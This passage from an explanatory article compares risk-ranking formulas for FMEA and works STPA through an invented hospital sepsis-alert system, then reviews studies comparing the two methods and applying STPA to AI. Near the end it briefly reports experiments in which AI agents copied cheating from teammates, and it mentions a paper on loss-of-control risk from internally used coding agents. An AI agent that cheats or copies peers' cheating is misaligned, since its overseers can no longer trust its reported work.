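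Wheeler prefers to write the three ratings side by side as a code and sort by the code. Row A becomes 934, row B 922 and row C 655. Relabelling can't change this order, but severity now overrides the other two ratings. A reader of the article points out that 811 would outrank 799, although the second failure is almost as severe, very frequent and very hard to detect.

In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low. The team looks up the priority in a table using its severity, occurrence and detection ratings. A high priority requires either an improvement or a written justification for not making one, while a low priority requires neither. Barsalou notes that ratings of 10, 6 and 2 give a high priority and ratings of 2, 6 and 10 give a low one, although both have an RPN of 120.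 SAE's standard now lets teams use either the RPN or the action priority.

The table involves no multiplication, and anyone can inspect its trade-offs. It still assigns low priority to some severe failures that teams believe to be rare. A failure rated 8 for severity and 1 for occurrence is low priority whatever its detection rating, even if no known test would reveal the fault. Teams must also still supply the same three ratings, so the table does not resolve the disagreement that Shebl found.

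Franceschini and Galetto propose a method that compares ratings without multiplying them. For each scale, the team takes the larger of two numbers, the failure's rating and 11 minus the importance of that scale (from 1 to 10). The smallest of the three results is the failure's priority:

priority = min over the three scales of max(11 − importance, rating)

If all three scales have an importance of 10, the priority is the failure's lowest rating. In their example of a cooling fan, a failure rated 5, 5, 4 (RPN 100) then ranks above one rated 6, 6, 3 (RPN 108). Teams can give severity more importance, but with equal importance, row 21 would still come last because its lowest rating is 1. The method also assumes that a 5 for severity is as bad as a 5 for occurrence, which the scales' definitions don't guarantee.

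*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) examines several other formulas. The simplest adds the ratings, and the 2018 international standard for FMEA includes it as an option. Adding makes sense if the scales are logarithmic, for example if each step up in occurrence means ten times as many failures. The sum can take every whole number from 3 to 30, but as many as 75 combinations of ratings share a single value. Ciani and colleagues find that every alternative they compare removes some defects and introduces others, and they consider the ordinary RPN still suitable in many cases.

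PTC's *Criticality Assessment Methods*, the documentation for a software product, describes a more cautious option. It first groups the failures that no other failure outranks on both severity and occurrence, then repeats the process for the rest. This uses only the order of the ratings on each scale, so renumbering them in the same order doesn't change the groups, but it often leaves failures tied.

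The choice of method changes which sepsis row comes first:

| Method | Row A (9, 3, 4) | Row B (9, 2, 2) | Row C (6, 5, 5) | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 108 | 36 | 150 | C |
| RPN with severities 7 to 10 doubled | 216 | 72 | 150 | A |
| Sum of ratings | 16 | 13 | 16 | A and C |
| Wheeler's code | 934 | 922 | 655 | A |
| Franceschini and Galetto, equal importance | 3 | 2 | 5 | C |
| PTC's groups | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1 | A and C |

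None of these methods ranks the alert overload first, because it isn't one of the rows. A ranking method can only reorder the failures a team has already listed. Even if the two hospital teams had agreed on every rating and used a perfect formula, omitted doses would still have been missing from both lists.

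## STPA as the alternative, and how the two methods compare

An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to prevent and works down to the commands that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the standard four-step instructions.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the losses. For the sepsis-alert system, these might be:

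- L1: A patient dies of sepsis or suffers lasting injury from it.
- L2: A patient suffers harm from unnecessary antibiotics.
- L3: A patient with another illness suffers harm because nurses are busy with sepsis alerts.

The hazards that could lead to them are:

- H1: A patient with signs of sepsis goes unexamined (L1).
- H2: A patient without sepsis is on antibiotics for it (L2).
- H3: Nurses have too little time for their other patients (L3).

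The opposite of each hazard is a safety constraint that the system has to enforce.

The analyst also draws a boundary around the system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, recommend including the parts that designers have some control over. The hospital controls the alert threshold and the nurses' rota, so both belong inside the boundary, while the number of patients who arrive with sepsis belongs outside it.

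### The control structure

Next comes a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, with feedback running the other way. As a table, the hospital's diagram looks like this:

| Controller | Command | Controlled | Feedback to the controller | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Set the threshold | Model | Monthly report on the model's sensitivity and specificity | Nurses answer every page |
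| Model | Send an alert | Nurse | Automatic report of undelivered pages | A delivered page leads to an examination |
| Nurse | Examine the patient, call a doctor | Patient's care | Signs at the bedside, scores on the dashboard | Most alerts are false |

The analyst now checks whether each controller's feedback would reveal that its assumption was wrong. The committee's feedback would not, because its monthly report covers only the model's accuracy. The nurses know they can't keep up, but they have no regular way to tell the committee. The analyst can therefore spot the cause of the alert overload before any patient is harmed.

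### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. The analyst tries all four on every command:

| | Committee: set the threshold | Model: send an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Lowers it when nurses already have more alerts than they can check | Sends an alert for a patient without sepsis when nurses are overloaded |
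| Withheld | Does not raise it when nurses have more alerts than they can check | Sends no alert for a patient with signs of sepsis |
| Mistimed | Raises it weeks after the ward loses staff | Sends the alert after the infection has become severe |
| Wrong duration | Keeps a temporary low threshold after the outbreak that justified it | Does not apply, because an alert is a single event |

The effect of a command depends on its context. On a ward with 21 spare nurse-hours a day, staff could check all 125 alerts that the lower threshold produces, so lowering it would raise the share of cases they catch from 75% to 90%. On the example ward, which has five spare hours, lowering the threshold cuts the share from 35% to 22%.

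### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analyst asks why a controller would give such a command. The committee might lower the threshold on an overloaded ward for several reasons:

- Nobody sends it a count of unanswered alerts.
- It therefore blames the model for the missed cases.
- Its usual practice is to lower the threshold whenever the ward misses cases.
- It sees staffing figures only once a year.

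No component fails in any of these scenarios. Other scenarios do involve failures. For example, the model may send no alert because a laboratory value arrives late, which is row A of the hospital's FMEA.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains a crash like Mars Polar Lander's in the same way. It traces the command to shut off the thrusters to a wrong process model caused by a false touchdown signal.

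The analyst turns the scenarios into safety requirements. For example, the hospital could send the committee a daily count of unanswered alerts. It could also forbid any threshold likely to produce more than 30 alerts a day, the most that nurses can check. Only the highest of the three thresholds considered earlier would meet that limit.

This example favors STPA because the scenario already included the overload before anyone drew the diagram. Studies that applied both methods to the same systems are a better test.

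### How much each method finds

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from one accident or failure and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, in which they listed safety requirements for the software.

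| Method | Share of requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The differences in requirements found were statistically significant, but the percentages are easy to misread. The three shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner pooled the three lists without removing duplicates, so a requirement on two lists counted twice. If so, the 44% means that students listed about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, not that they found 44% of all the requirements there were to find. They also took 23% longer with STPA, so they listed only about 10% more per minute.

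The result for requirement types is weaker evidence. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their categories partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a choice that probably favours STPA, the method she designed. Even so, FMEA was only seven points behind. Each average comes from only three group reports, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

The other two comparisons found no such gap in numbers. Sulaman and colleagues compared their 21-row FMEA of a collision-avoidance system with an earlier STPA of the same system, which listed 22 hazards. A different analyst did each analysis, and the two took about the same time, according to estimates made afterwards.

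In their 2023 study of text-to-image software, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to three stages of a product's life. They based the analyses on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had built or evaluated such models. The totals came out equal, at 47 each:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
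| Combining several models in a product | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

The equal totals are weak evidence of how thorough either method is. Rismani and colleagues describe several of the lists as non-exhaustive. The same lead analyst also wrote both sets, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

### What each method finds

Which hazards each method finds matters more for Leveson's argument than how many it finds. Sulaman and colleagues give two different counts of the overlap. Their table of matches shows 11 hazards found only with STPA, 8 only with FMEA and 11 with both, while their diagram gives 9, 8 and 13. The diagram appears to count matching FMEA rows, and two of the STPA hazards each match two rows.

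They also sorted the hazards by type. Interactions between components made up 18% of the hazards found only with STPA, 27% of those found with both methods and none of those found only with FMEA. In the table, these percentages correspond to two hazards out of 11 and three out of 11. The FMEA analyst therefore found three of the five interaction hazards, and the STPA analyst found all five. This contradicts the claim that FMEA cannot find interactions, and a difference of two hazards only slightly supports the claim that STPA is better at finding them. Neither analyst found any hazards from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input, so the study is a poor test of how the methods handle organisations.

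STPA had a clearer advantage in explaining causes. For most hazards, the STPA analyst listed communication errors and delays alongside broken parts and software faults. The FMEA described causes in less detail.

The eight hazards found only with FMEA count against Leveson's claim in *An STPA Primer* (2013) that the causes found with STPA are a superset of those found with other techniques. For example, the STPA list had no counterpart to the attacker who poses as a measuring device, the failure ranked last in the FMEA. A better analyst might have found it with STPA, so this doesn't refute her claim about what the method can do in principle, but it shows that a team can't assume its own STPA will cover everything an FMEA would.

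Some of the other differences may come from how Sulaman and colleagues matched hazards between the two methods. For example, one FMEA row covers a faulty radar or camera, and the STPA analyst listed malfunctioning radar and cameras as a cause of incorrect input to the collision controller, but the researchers counted these entries as separate hazards, each found with only one method.

The text-to-image study shows more clearly where the methods differ. Using both, Rismani and colleagues found that a language filter could remove new English words from the training data. Twelve of the 22 FMEA failure modes for that stage had clear social or ethical implications, so FMEA was not limited to technical faults. But only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements could send its filtering rules to the product team too late. At the next stage, STPA also showed that the product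 team never saw the results of the filter on finished images, so it might set the wrong limits on the model.

The reason is that the two methods required them to write down different things. Their FMEA of the training data had a row for each filtering step, but none for sending the rules to the product team. If they had included one, "rules arrive late" would have been an obvious failure mode. For the STPA, they first had to draw the two teams and the instructions passing between them.

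### Use on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA into a guide for AI called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They tried it on three cases: a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to set insulin doses with reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards), and text-to-image software that artists use for storyboards. The four steps worked in all three, with some changes:

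- Losses can include privacy, creativity and reputation as well as injury.
- The boundary goes around the process of developing or using the system, because developers choose the data and design but have little direct control over what a model learns.
- An AI system has no fixed place in the control structure. If a hospital requires physicians to follow the sepsis alerts, the model is a controller above them. If physicians are free to ignore the alerts, the alerts are feedback.
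- Loss scenarios include changes to the AI system, such as retraining or wider use, that outpace its safeguards.

The Dutch case resembles the invented hospital. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon identified twelve unsafe control actions in the model's clinical use, including issuing too many alerts. They warned that clinicians might ignore the alerts or switch them off. This was a prediction, since the hospital was running the model only for research and clinicians were not acting on its output.

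However, they left nurses out of the control diagram "for simplicity". They could therefore find that physicians might tire of alerts, but their analysis could not account for the nurses' workload. The same diagram would have made the invented hospital's problem easy to miss.

These cases show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but not that it works better than FMEA, because the sepsis and insulin systems had no FMEA for comparison. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to AI companies' internal use of coding agents. The paper accepts that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards.

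### Limits of STPA

STPA depends on the analyst's judgement at every step, and the missing nurses show how much the choice of boundary matters. FMEA has the same weakness because the analyst chooses its rows. Shebl measured the effect for FMEA by giving two hospital teams the same task, but none of the three comparisons had two teams carry out an STPA of the same system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists.

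They also acknowledge that commands and feedback poorly describe some human relationships, such as joint decisions and social influence. The same problem could arise with teams of AI agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating from teammates who had no authority over them. An analyst could draw this influence as information passing between equals, but the search for unsafe control actions covers only commands. The analyst would have to consider the copying later, as a reason for some other unsafe command.

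STPA can also take a lot of work. Rismani and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours per stage of the text-to-image product with either method. The PHASE guide says to expect at least two to five loss scenarios for every unsafe control action. At that rate, the 22 unsafe control actions for the training data alone would lead to 44 to 110 scenarios. Sulaman and colleagues rated the search for causes as the hard part of STPA because it turns up so many of them. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

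STPA has no built-in way to rank these scenarios by likelihood. One reason, according to Leveson's theory, is that a missing requirement is not a random event like the breakdown of a worn part, so it has no failure rate to estimate. But a hospital that can't fix everything at once still has to choose what to fix first. Severity alone may not help much, since about 70% of the hazards in the collision-avoidance STPA were categorized as catastrophic. If the hospital also rates likelihood, it faces many of the same difficulties as an FMEA team.

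The most important gap is in the evidence that STPA prevents accidents. All three comparisons counted entries on lists, and none followed a system into use to see whether it became safer. Sulaman and colleagues describe an earlier study of an air-traffic procedure, in which Leveson and others used STPA to find 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses. That result is useful, but Sulaman and colleagues also note that the people who had previously compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had helped to develop STPA. *An STPA Primer* fairly points out that few of the older techniques have been scientifically evaluated either. Hospitals could start by comparing each method's list with the incidents that staff report, as Shebl and colleagues did for FMEA.
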